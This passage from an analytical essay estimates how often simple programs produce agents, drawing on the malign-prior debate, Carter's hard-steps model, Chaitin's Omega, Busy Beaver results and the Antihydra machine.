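To define the probability P(T, S), a theory of emergence therefore also needs a frame F, which covers the boundary, the default and the machine, and a threshold θ, above which a process counts as an agent. Once F and θ are fixed, P(T, S; F, θ) has a definite value, even if no one can compute it. At a low threshold, this value will depend heavily on the frame, because simple programs contain many processes like thermostats. At a high threshold, one could try to prove bounds on it that hold for every frame in a broad class.

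## What a theory of emergence must predict and what it can leave out

People who say that simple programs produce agents often mean more than a statement about the probability P(T, S; F, θ). Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), an essay that restates Christiano's argument, moves within a few sentences from the shortness of Life's rule to the likelihood that agents will appear in such a world, and then to their growing control over it. Different evidence bears on each step, so it helps to separate four claims:

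- existence: some program of at most n bits produces an agent;
- frequency: programs that produce agents carry at least a stated share of the total weight;
- time: agents appear within a stated number of steps;
- dominance: agents, once they have appeared, come to control most of their world.

If a computer could simulate our physics, a very short program is enough to produce agents. The program runs all programs in rotation and keeps adding new ones to the list, so it eventually runs one that simulates our physics. In a compact language, this scheduler takes only a few hundred bits. But if it gives each n-bit program a 2^-n share of its time, a universe that takes 1,000 bits to specify gets about one step in every 10^301. The agents in that universe also can't affect any other program, so they never control more than a tiny fraction of the run.

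Our own universe is a better example, because its agents arose from its laws. The length of the program it needs is unclear. The standard models of particle physics and cosmology have 31 free parameters, according to Vidal (2010), in *Computational and Biological Analogies for Understanding Fine-Tuned Parameters in Physics*. Physicists have to measure these numbers because the theories don't supply them. At 12 decimal digits each, they would take about 1,240 bits, or 155 bytes, not counting the equations and the starting state. Vidal expects deeper theories to explain many of these numbers, which could shorten the program considerably.

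We can infer little about how often programs produce agents from one program that did. Estimating the frequency would require sampling many programs and counting the agents, but so far researchers have only counted replicators, in a few small systems. The debate in physics over fine-tuning, the idea that life could not have emerged if certain constants had been slightly different, offers an indirect hint. If this idea is right, most programs that differ from our universe's only in those constants are lifeless. A reviewer of Xu's essay asked how many worlds with agents there are below a given program length, and complained that none of the counterarguments in the essay addresses this.

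Claims about time depend on how many attempts a world makes at once. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability ε, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) applies this formula to life on other planets, and it applies equally to regions of a grid. With ε = 10^−12, a billion attempts produce a success in about one run in a thousand, and ten trillion attempts almost always do. A larger world can therefore make up for a shorter run. On an infinite random grid in Life, the number of attempts N is unlimited, and any agent that could be built there already exists somewhere at step zero, surrounded by an empty border as wide as we like. Effects travel at most one cell per step, so a border a million cells wide protects the agent for at least a million steps. On such a grid, the useful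 quantities are the number of agents per cell and how fast that number grows.

The argument that agents will come to dominate their world is that more resources help with almost any goal, so agents will tend to expand. After nearly 14 billion years, however, no agents visibly control most of our universe, which is some evidence against a quick takeover. In *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson estimates that life which spreads far enough to be visible from a great distance appears about once per million galaxies. Agents may take control later, but a world can evidently produce them and go a long time without coming under their control.

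### Metacosmology

In a LessWrong review of Xu's essay, Kosoy describes a far more ambitious theory. In Kosoy's story, wizards summon a highly intelligent being with no memories. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid or a clump of water, and it invents "metacosmology" to find out. Metacosmology is the study of "the distribution of possible universes with simple laws that produce intelligent life", and of the minds and civilisations that arise in them. The being can't predict what happens in any one of these universes in much detail, but it can estimate some aggregate statistics.

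Metacosmology therefore needs more than P. It also needs to know what the agents want and what resources they have. Kosoy gives no formula, but one way to write the target is

$$D(g,r)=\frac{\sum_p w(p)\,N_p(g,r)}{\sum_p w(p)\,N_p}$$

where N_p is the number of civilisations in the world of program p, and N_p(g, r) is the number of those with goal g and resources r. In infinite worlds, the number per cell would have to replace the total.

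Suppose there are only two inhabited worlds. World A has weight 3/4 and one civilisation, which controls a million cells. World B has weight 1/4 and nine civilisations, which control a thousand cells each. If we pick a civilisation at random, with probability proportional to its world's weight, it comes from world B 75% of the time. If we pick a controlled cell in the same way, it comes from world A 99.7% of the time. Anyone who asks what agents in simple programs typically want has to say whether they are averaging over civilisations or over controlled cells.

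Vidal's book *The Beginning and the End* (2013) proposes a related project, "artificial cosmogenesis", the study of alternative cosmic evolutions. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) addresses the narrower question of whether observers would be likely to find themselves in a universe like ours if intelligence requires four very improbable evolutionary steps. It compares only versions of known physics, which are a tiny part of the space of programs.

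A reader of Kosoy's review found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any metacosmological argument. Kosoy replied that this difficulty came only from not knowing metacosmology, and asked the reader to imagine that it could explain the precise values of physical constants. That would be impressive evidence, but nobody has derived a constant this way, and metacosmology has not yet been developed into a theory.

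### What statistical mechanics leaves out

Kosoy's hope for aggregate statistics resembles what physicists achieve with gases. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and no one could follow their paths. Its pressure nevertheless depends, to a good approximation, on only three quantities:

$$p=\frac{NkT}{V}$$

The pressure of an ideal gas is NkT/V, where N is the number of molecules, T the temperature, V the volume, and k a constant of nature. Random fluctuations have a relative size of roughly 1/√N, or six parts in a trillion. Statistical mechanics, the theory behind this formula, leaves out the molecules' trajectories because the pressure hardly depends on them.

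A theory of emergence could likewise leave out which planet or patch of grid produces the first agent, what its body looks like, and which individual it is. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) make a similar proposal for biology in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They suggest that evolution on Earth may have been broadly predictable, and that something like humans may have been a probable outcome, though they don't think *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable.

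Programs are harder to average over than gas molecules. One molecule that swerves has almost no effect on the pressure, but one replicator that forms in an empty world can fill it with copies. Such an event won't average out, so the theory has to give its probability. It is also harder to choose the weights. Physicists give equal weight to all microscopic states with the same energy, and experiments bear out the resulting predictions. For programs, the weights depend on the choice of universal machine, and a few short programs might have most of the total weight of those that produce agents. Xu thinks that one simple universe might account for most of the influence that agents have on a given version of the prior. The statistics of agents' goals would then mostly reflect the peculiarities of that universe.

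### A product of steps

The frequency claim becomes easier to study if we divide the route to an agent into stages:

$$P\;\ge\;p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4$$

- p₁ is the probability that a program produces stable structure, patterns that last long enough to serve as parts of something larger;
- p₂ is the probability that replicators appear, given stable structure;
- p₃ is the probability that selection among the replicators becomes open-ended, so that new kinds keep appearing;
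- p₄ is the probability that open-ended selection produces general intelligence, the ability to plan in unfamiliar situations.

All four depend on the budget of time and memory. The formula has an inequality sign because agents might arise in other ways, for example in a program that searches directly for good players of some game.

Each factor must be conditional on the stage before it. Brewer and colleagues illustrate this with birthplaces: the share of people born in Sydney is the share born in Australia times the share of Australians born in Sydney. Their best-known example from astronomy is the Drake equation, which multiplies such proportions to estimate the number of detectable civilisations. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) instead uses rates, which also give information about time. In its model, a planet passes from no life to primitive life, then to intelligent life, then to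 a space age.

Errors multiply along the chain. If we know only that each factor lies between 1/10 and 1/1,000, the product lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a trillion. Better experiments on replicators would narrow p₂, but most of that range would remain.

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why p₃ and p₄ might be small. A genome carries instructions for the molecules that read genomes, so neither the code nor its interpreter is of much use without the other. The code C specifies an interpreter I = f(C), and the resulting organism preserves and reproduces the code, C = g(I). Evolution has to reach a pair that satisfies both equations at once and stays stable despite noise. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that life on Earth passed through two such bottlenecks, the genetic code and symbolic language, and that these make technological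 societies rare. They define the bottleneck without reference to chemistry, so the idea can be applied to programs, but they do not estimate the probability of getting through it.

### The 16-byte estimate

Xu estimated the length of a program whose world contains agents. Xu allows about 6 bytes for the rule of Life, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for an output channel, which is the rule for reading bits out of the world. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, which Xu then widens to a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

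The figure for the rule has the best support, since people who compete to write very short programs have written Life. Xu lists versions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages and takes the shortest, adding that a friend puts its real information content nearer 4 bytes. Xu uses the shortest because agents who want influence can concentrate on the machines that make their own world simple. This is a reasonable way to estimate influence, but estimating frequency requires choosing the machine in advance. The 96-byte version is 720 bits longer than the 6-byte one, which makes its weight about 10^217 times smaller.

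The starting pattern is a guess: Xu thinks that one of the patterns in an eight-by-eight square, which takes eight bytes to specify, would lead to intelligent life, but admits to not being an expert. The smallest pattern in Life that grows for ever has 10 cells, and a 12-cell replicator exists in HighLife, a variant of Life. But a pattern can grow for ever by repeatedly laying down the same debris, and HighLife has a slightly different rule, so we can't infer from either example whether any of the 2^64 possible squares leads to open-ended selection. The combined weight of these programs is 2^−128 if exactly one square does, 2^−64 if all of them do, and zero if none does.

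A safer way to get agents into Life is to write a short program that lays out every finite pattern somewhere on an infinite grid. It lists all one-by-one squares, then all two-by-two squares and so on, with wide empty borders between them. Life can run any program, so one of these patterns is a computer that simulates our physics, if our physics can be simulated. The program should fit easily into 1,000 bytes. Xu's upper figure is therefore plausible as a claim that agents exist somewhere on the grid, although agents that appear in this way are extremely rare and may never control anything outside their borders.

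The 2-byte estimate for the output channel also assumes that the agents control nearly everything. Xu suggests reading one particular cell at long, regular intervals, with both the cell and the interval easy to specify. The agents can use this channel only if they control that cell. A short address is enough if they control nearly everything, but if they hold only one of 10^30 regions of equal size, specifying that region takes about 100 bits, or 12 bytes.

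### What our own case can tell us

Earth is the only place where anyone has seen the whole sequence from simple matter to general intelligence, and we were bound to observe such a case. In a universe with 10^24 planets, observers would exist whether one planet in two produced them or only one in 10^20, and all of them would live on planets where the whole sequence had occurred.

Brewer and colleagues describe a procedure that closely fits our question. We run a large simulation in which beings may or may not arise, and if any do, we pick one at random and read out its details. Suppose N beings arise, N_k of them of the same kind k as Alice. The probability that one exactly like Alice exists is about N_k ε for a tiny ε, and the probability of then picking her is 1/N, so the product is proportional to N_k/N. Alice's existence is therefore evidence about how common her kind is among observers,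 but not direct evidence about how many observers there are. Another rule, the self-indication assumption, favours theories that make Alice's existence more likely, and so tends to favour universes with many observers. Philosophers dispute which rule is right, so we can't determine the size of P from our existence alone.

The timing of life on Earth is some evidence of how quickly life tends to start. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) compares the hypotheses that life starts fast and that it starts slowly, allowing for the fact that a late start would have left no time for us to evolve. Under the usual conditions, the evidence favours a fast start by a factor of at least T/(2t), where T is the total time for which the Earth can support life and t is the delay before life's first trace. With oceans 4.4 billion years ago, fossils from 3.7 billion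 years ago, and a billion habitable years to come, this minimum is 5.4/1.4, or about 4 to 1. If life began within 200 million years of the oceans, it is 13.5 to 1. This is respectable evidence, but not enough to persuade someone who already considers a fast start a million times less likely than a slow one. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) cites Spiegel and Turner's analysis, which found that the single case of the Earth was compatible with life's origin being either nearly certain or astronomically improbable. Brewer and colleagues also conclude that the early start does not rule out pessimistic estimates.

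### Carter's hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter proposed a way to learn from how late humans appeared in Earth's history. The Earth was then thought to be about halfway through its habitable life. If evolution typically took much less time than that to produce intelligent observers, Carter argued, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. If it typically took much longer, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would tend to do so late. Carter preferred the second explanation, because it would be a coincidence if the pace of evolution matched the lifetime of a star.

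In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) set out the mathematics. A step is hard if its expected waiting time is much longer than the time available, τ. If observers require n hard steps, the probability of finishing all of them by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among the few planets that finish, the average arrival time is

$$\bar t=\frac{n}{n+1}\,\tau$$

Carter took τ to be about 6 billion years, of which 5 billion have passed. Setting n/(n + 1) equal to 5/6 gives n = 5. With other evidence from fossils, Carter settled on five steps, or six if life began on Mars.

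Suppose that each of the five steps has an expected waiting time of 60 billion years and that they must happen in order. The chance of completing them within 6 billion years is about 1 in 13 million. With waiting times of 600 billion years, it falls to about 1 in 1.2 trillion. Yet in both cases, on the planets that complete all five steps in time, the last step happens after about 5 billion years on average. We can therefore use the date of our arrival to estimate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

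This matters little for the frequency claim. If a single program contains 10^24 planets, odds of 1 in 1.2 trillion per planet still make agents almost certain to emerge somewhere in it, so A(p, T, S) = 1 for a large enough budget. Hard steps raise the budget that a world needs. A simulation with room for only a thousand planets would almost certainly produce no agents at either level of difficulty, even with laws exactly like ours.

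Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. The usual candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans, partly because each seems to have happened only once. But other instances may have died out without leaving a trace, or the first success may have taken the available niche and prevented a second. For example, the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, turned a photosynthetic bacterium into an organelle about 100 million years ago. Biologists had long thought that this kind of change had happened only once in complex cells. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, their fossils would not have shown that it had happened twice.

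Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to oxygen. Humans need more than half of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years. If the window for humans to evolve opened then and closes a billion years from now, we arrived 29% of the way through it. Even one hard step would put the average arrival at 50%, so our timing is no evidence for hard steps after the window opened.

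Carter had considered this argument and rejected it. Living things produced the oxygen, so he counted its rise among the biological steps. Mills and colleagues reply that, once photosynthesis had evolved, the rise may have been only a matter of time. They acknowledge that if it was unlikely, there would still be hard steps, though geological ones, and they don't claim to have falsified Carter's model.

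Hanson accepts that any one of the transitions might have waited for the right environment, but objects that the gaps between transitions are similar to one another and to the time the Earth has left. Hard steps would explain this similarity, which would be a coincidence if the delays had separate environmental causes. The objection is fair, though the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. With five hard steps, the model predicts that the gaps typically vary by about 85% of their average length. The gaps that Mills and colleagues calculate average 0.84 billion years and vary by 0.2 to 0.4 billion, so they are somewhat more regular than the model predicts. People also chose the list of transitions after seeing the fossil record.

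Observing the atmospheres of other planets could help to show whether there were hard steps. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps, but they should be rare if photosynthesis was one. Either result would improve estimates for worlds with our physical laws. It would be of little use for estimating p₂ or p₃ in Life, where there is no oxygen and nobody knows what would have the same role.

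### Whether we live in the simplest universe with life

We might also learn something about other programs from the laws of our own universe. One might think that if universes with simpler laws produced intelligent life, we would probably be in one of them. We aren't, which suggests that our laws are close to the simplest that can produce intelligent life.

Christiano doubts this, partly because the ordering of universes by simplicity depends on the choice of universal machine. The simplest inhabited universes may be shorter to describe than a universal machine, so a modest change of language could reorder them completely. There may be some language in which our universe comes first, but someone who writes a prior in Python has no particular reason to have chosen it. Also, a program that is good at prediction needs an output channel that its inhabitants can control, and the shortest combined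 description of laws and channel may not have the shortest laws. Christiano adds that the malign prior argument doesn't depend on simpler universes, and that the original version assumed agents in a universe about as complex as ours.

The density of life may matter even more. Christiano suspects that the simplest inhabited universes are enormous and nearly empty, while most young civilisations live in slightly more complex universes where life is common. Suppose one universe has laws 50 bits longer than another's but 2^60 times as many observers per unit of volume. If we weight each universe by the universal prior and pick a location in it at random, we are about a thousand times more likely to find an observer in the more complex one.

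The same calculation applies to Xu's 128-bit world. Our known constants alone take about 1,240 bits, so on the same machine Xu's world would have roughly 2^1,100 times the weight of ours. If observers were common in it, almost all observers chosen in this way would live there or somewhere equally simple. Our complicated physics is therefore evidence against short programs that produce worlds where observers are common, provided that our physics has no much shorter description and that this is the right way to choose observers. It is not evidence against short programs whose agents are extremely sparse, because sparsity can cancel the advantage in weight. The million-cell computers that form by chance on a random grid, at one position in 2^1,000,000, are rare enough to cancel it many times over.

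## Undecidable programs and probabilistic predictions about them

If we fix a test for agents and a budget of T steps, we can find out whether a program produces an agent within the budget by running it and applying the test as it goes. Without a budget, running the program can show that an agent appears but never that none will, because the first agent might appear at the next step. No algorithm can determine for every program whether an agent will ever appear, even by analysing the code instead of running it.

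### A program that waits for another program to halt

The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts, a result that goes back to Turing's 1936 paper. If one could, a program could run that algorithm on its own code and then do the opposite of the prediction.

Suppose that an algorithm D could tell, for every program, whether an agent ever appears in its run. Take any program q whose halting we want to know about, and a program a that certainly produces an agent, for example by spelling out a finished one bit by bit. Join them into a new program r:

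1. run q;
2. if q halts, run a.

If q halts, r goes on to produce an agent. If q runs forever, r never reaches the second step. It seems we could therefore apply D to r to learn whether q halts, for any q. Since no algorithm can do that, D can't exist.

This proof has a gap, because q might itself contain an agent. If q simulates a universe like ours and never halts, r still contains agents. D then correctly answers yes, and we would wrongly conclude that q halts.

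We can close the gap by asking whether an agent appears in an output region, a part of the memory that q can't touch. On a Turing machine, r can keep q's work on the odd-numbered squares of the tape and reserve the even-numbered squares for a. An agent then appears in the output region exactly when q halts, whatever happens on the odd squares. So no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether an agent ever appears in its output region.

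For agents anywhere in memory, the original argument still shows that D would decide halting for every program without agents, because if D finds no agent in q, its answer about r reliably indicates whether q halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 25-state Turing machine that halts only if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, which would refute Goldbach's conjecture of 1742. This machine only adds up primes, so it probably contains no agent, and in that case D would settle the conjecture.

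To turn this into a full proof, we need a family of programs that contain no agents but whose halting is still undecidable. John Conway, the inventor of Life, found a candidate in 1972. Each program starts with a whole number and repeatedly applies a simple formula, chosen according to the remainder when the current number is divided by some fixed number. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) recounts Conway's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such program and starting number, whether the sequence reaches 1. Whether these programs are free of agents depends on the frame. Conway's proof makes the number encode the whole memory of a computer, so the programs could contain agents under a frame that allows elaborate decoding. Under a frame that doesn't allow this, they contain only arithmetic, and then the question of whether agents appear anywhere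 is undecidable too.

Undecidability also affects individual programs. A program can search for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and halt if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, it never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms are not enough to prove this. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state machine of this kind for a closely related set of axioms. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the community that studies such machines, reports a Twitter user's claim to have found one for ZFC itself with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, and to have cut it to 256 states by 30 September 2026. A computer-checkable version of the proof was not yet finished. At about ten bits per table entry, a 256-state machine would take up 640 bytes. If q is such a machine, we can't prove from the standard axioms that r's output region stays empty.

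Consider all programs of at most n bits that ever produce an agent in their output region, and let B(n) be the longest time any of them takes to do so. If we could compute an upper limit on B(n), we could decide whether any n-bit program ever produces an agent by running it for that long. That question is undecidable, so B(n) must grow faster than any computable function. Blanchard and colleagues use the same reasoning for the record running times in the Busy Beaver game. No computable formula can give a time by which all these programs have produced agents, though a theory can still give one for typical programs.

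### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the function a program computes. The function is the relation between the program's inputs and outputs, and a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

Two programs can compute the same function in very different ways. For example, one program might print 0 and stop, while another simulates a planet for four billion years, erases everything, then prints 0 and stops. Their output is the same, but only the second contains agents. The emergence of agents is therefore a property of a program's run, not of the function it computes, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

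Some properties of runs are decidable. For example, if a Turing machine with 100 states starts on a blank tape and moves its head at every step, we can decide whether it ever moves left. As long as it has only moved right, it has read only blank squares, so its current state determines what it does next. If it hasn't moved left within 101 steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same moves and never move left. Because some properties are decidable, the claim that the emergence of agents is undecidable needs its own proof.

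Rice's theorem does apply if we make the history of the world part of the output. For example, a program could take a time t and print the complete state of a simulated world at that time. Whether the printed history contains an agent is then a property of the function the program computes, so it is undecidable.

### The weight of agent-producing programs

A theory of emergence does not have to give the right answer for each program. It might be enough to know the total weight of the programs that produce agents. A famous number of this type, for halting instead of agents, is Gregory Chaitin's halting probability:

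$$\Omega=\sum_{p\text{ halts}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Ω is the probability that a universal machine halts if coin tosses supply its program. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the programs' probabilities from exceeding 1.

Chaitin showed that the first n binary digits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. Suppose a toy machine has only the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111, and we know that Ω is 0.101 in binary, or 5/8. We run all four in rotation. After a while, 0 and 110 have halted. Together they contribute 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 to Ω. If either of the other two halted, the total would exceed Ω, so both must run for ever.

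We can define a similar number for agents:

$$\Omega_A=\sum_{p\text{ ever produces an agent in its output region}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

This number is at least as hard to compute. Turning q into r adds a fixed number of bits, c, to its length. Given the first n + c digits of Ω_A, we could run all programs in rotation until those that had produced agents accounted for all of these digits. Any program of up to n + c bits that had not produced an agent by then never would. For each q of up to n bits, we would therefore know whether r produces an agent, and so whether q halts. This means that no algorithm can print all the digits of Ω_A, and that we can prove the values of only finitely many of them from the standard axioms.

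The argument does not apply to the first c digits, where c includes the length of the agent-producing program a and might be in the hundreds or thousands, so a rough estimate may be possible. In 2002, Cristian Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu computed the first 64 binary digits of Ω for one universal machine. A theory of emergence could be useful with much less precision. Knowing whether Ω_A is closer to 2^−30 or to 2^−300 would be a great advance.

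Lower bounds on Ω_A are easier to prove than upper bounds, because a single agent-producing program supplies one. To prove that Ω_A is below 2^−30, we would have to show that no program of 30 bits or fewer produces an agent, since any one that did would bring Ω_A to at least that value. There are at most about a billion such programs, and checking them all may be feasible, since the proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value classified 181,385,789 machines. But longer programs that produce agents also add to Ω_A, and there are infinitely many longer programs, so the proof would have to rule out agents in whole families of programs at once.

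### How many programs are hard to predict?

The undecidability proofs concern algorithms that are right about every program. An algorithm that is allowed to give no answer for some programs can do much better. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov, 2006) uses a model in which the tape has a left end, and a machine stops if its head falls off that end. All machines with n states have equal weight.

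Hamkins and Miasnikov's algorithm runs a machine until it stops or repeats a state, and in the second case it gives no answer. Until a state repeats, each move comes from a table entry that the machine hasn't used before, so in a random machine the direction of each move is like a fair coin toss. A walk governed by fair coin tosses that starts at the left end of the tape is certain to fall off eventually, and in a machine with many states it will probably do so before any state repeats. The share of machines without an answer therefore tends to zero as the number of states grows, but slowly, and it is still a few per cent for machines with a million states.

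This theorem about halting is not very encouraging for a theory of emergence. The machines it settles stop before repeating a state, so they do almost nothing, and any machine that produces an agent is in the small remainder. The result also depends on the tape having an end. If the tape is endless in both directions, no machine can run off it, and the easiest machines to settle are those with no instruction to halt, which make up about 13.5% of the total for large n. The result doesn't carry over to the universal prior either, where a program that the algorithm fails to settle has a fixed weight that doesn't shrink as we consider longer programs.

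The Busy Beaver project provides better evidence, because its researchers had to deal with the difficult machines too. Blanchard and colleagues determined whether each five-state, two-symbol machine halts when started on a blank tape. General methods settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps and then loops forever. So a run can look irregular for longer than anyone could directly simulate and still settle into simple behaviour.

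Nobody knows how to determine whether some six-state machines halt. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports 608 undecided machines as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. The count was 964 on 8 September, and the September bulletin attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers. The count therefore partly reflects how hard people and AI systems have tried to decide these machines.

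### Irreducibility and coarse-graining

Even if a question is decidable, the answer may take too long to compute. In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many simple programs are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do much faster than by running them. A limited version of this claim is a theorem. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts within T steps while using far fewer than T steps itself. If such a method existed, a program could apply it to itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. The theorem only rules out methods that work for all programs, so a particular program may still have a shortcut.

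Rule 90, a one-dimensional cellular automaton, can be predicted with much less computation than direct simulation takes. A cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now. From a random start, the result looks like noise. If we apply the rule twice, the cell's own state cancels out, so the cell is live after two steps if exactly one of the two cells two places away was live at the start. The same cancellation works for 4, 8, 16 or any higher power of two steps. To find a cell's state after 1,024 steps, we need only the starting states of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right, whereas a direct simulation would take about a million updates.

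The shortcut also gives a simpler description of the automaton. If we look only at every second cell and every second step, we see rule 90 again. This is an example of coarse-graining, where we group cells into blocks, keep only part of the information about each block, and look for a rule that predicts the blocks' future from that information alone. In work published in 2004 and 2006, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld searched for such descriptions of the 256 simplest one-dimensional automata. Using blocks of at most four cells, they found descriptions for 240 of the automata, including rule 110, which is universal. They concluded that a system can be irreducible in detail and still be predictable on a larger scale.

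This answers Wolfram for anyone interested in the quantities that the coarse description keeps. But Israeli and Goldenfeld could discard any information that prevented them from finding a simple rule, so their coarse description may not keep the information needed to identify agents. In a universal automaton, we can't use a fully predictable coarse description to determine, for every starting pattern, whether an agent ever appears in the output region, because that question is undecidable. Coarse-graining could still be useful for average quantities, such as the density of stable patterns or replicators, as it is for pressure in a gas.

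### Probabilities for questions that have definite answers

We can estimate the probability that agents appear within a limited compute budget by running randomly drawn programs, but this works badly if agents are rare. If we run N programs and find no agents, we can be 95% confident only that the probability is below about 3/N. Showing that it is below one in a trillion would take about 3 trillion runs, each long enough for life to evolve.

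The alternative is to reason about the programs without running them, as mathematicians often do with unsolved problems. Each program either produces an agent or doesn't, so a probability here describes the state of our reasoning and not any randomness in the program. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to make such heuristic estimates precise. Their central principle is that if we know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how the two are related, we should estimate the probability of both by multiplying:

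$$P(A\text{ and }B)\approx P(A)\,P(B)$$

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability 1/(ln N)², which implies that there are infinitely many twin primes. We can make this estimate without proving anything about how the two events are related, but we should correct it for the relations we know about. For instance, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. With all the known corrections, and an adjustment for small numbers being prime more often, the formula predicts 8,248 pairs below one million, compared with an actual count of 8,169.

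The same reasoning can also go completely wrong. Applied to x and x + 1, it predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance variation, since a range may contain somewhat more or fewer twin primes than expected. The second is the possibility that someone will notice a relation that overturns the estimate, and the calculated probability does not include it.

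The Game of Life shows how serious the second kind can be for emergence. Suppose that a share p of cells is live and that all cells are independent. Then the share of live cells at the next step is

$$p'=28\,p^3(1-p)^5(3-p)$$

If the grid starts with a fair coin toss for each cell, p is 0.5 and the formula gives 27.3% after one step, which is exactly right because the coin tosses are independent. If we keep applying the formula, the share of live cells settles at 37%, but on a real grid it falls to about 3%. After the first step the cells are no longer independent, because live cells survive only in certain arrangements, such as blocks and beehives. The presumption of independence therefore fails when structure starts to form, and a theory of emergence has to predict that structure. An estimate of how often replicators or agents appear will need specific arguments about how their parts come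 to be related.

Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They call this a heuristic estimator. It should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give estimates that add up correctly. They list six such properties and know of no estimator that has them all. They also don't expect every valid argument to improve the estimate, because noticing only one of two relations that cancel each other out gives a worse estimate than noticing neither.

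### Antihydra

Antihydra, a Turing machine with six states and two symbols, is a good test of this approach. The contributor mxdys reported its unusual behaviour in June 2024, and Racheline soon worked out what it computes. It starts with x = 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even, or with (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. It halts if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

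A counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 for each even number in the sequence and goes down by 1 for each odd number. Antihydra halts if the counter reaches −1. The first eight numbers are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and 135, and after each one the counter is at 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 10.

Nobody has found a pattern in which numbers are odd, so suppose that each is odd or even with equal probability, independently of the others. The counter then follows a random walk. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* works out the chance P(n) that it ever reaches −1 from a value of n. The next value is n − 1 or n + 2, so

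$$P(n)=\tfrac12P(n-1)+\tfrac12P(n+2)$$

If we try a solution of the form rⁿ, we get r³ − 2r + 1 = 0. The only root between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Since P(−1) must be 1 and P(n) must shrink as n grows, the answer is

$$P(n)=\left(\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\right)^{n+1}$$

Before the first number, when the counter is at 0, this gives a 61.8% chance of halting. After three even numbers in a row, the counter is at 6 and the chance is 3.4%. The counter rises by an average of half a point per number, so the longer the machine has run, the less likely it is ever to halt. Researchers have followed it for 2^38 numbers, or about 275 billion, and the counter is now above 2^37. The chance that it will ever halt is therefore less than 1 in 10^28,000,000,000.

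This calculation was possible only because Antihydra has a shortcut. The machine stores x as a row of about x ones on its tape, and after 275 billion operations x has about 48 billion digits, so no one could run the machine that far step by step. A program can be reducible enough for us to compute its distant future even when nobody can prove whether it ever halts.

The coin-toss assumption is provably exact when averaged over starting numbers. Each possible sequence of k odd and even results occurs for exactly one starting number from 0 to 2^k − 1. For k = 4, nine of the sixteen starting numbers make the counter reach −1 within four operations: the eight odd numbers, which do so on the first operation, and 6, which gives the sequence 6, 9, 13, 19. The random walk also has a 9/16 probability of reaching −1 within four steps. As k grows, the share of starting numbers that reach −1 within k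 operations approaches 61.8%.

So we can prove what happens on average without being able to prove what happens when the sequence starts with 8. A theory of emergence could similarly give good estimates for a class of programs but leave questions open about nearly all its interesting members. The average can also be misleading about individual cases. If Antihydra's rule started with 0, it would produce 0 forever, and because 0 is even, it would never halt. The random walk still gives that case a 61.8% chance of halting. Nobody has found such a pattern in the sequence that starts with 8, but the tiny probability above assumes there isn't one.

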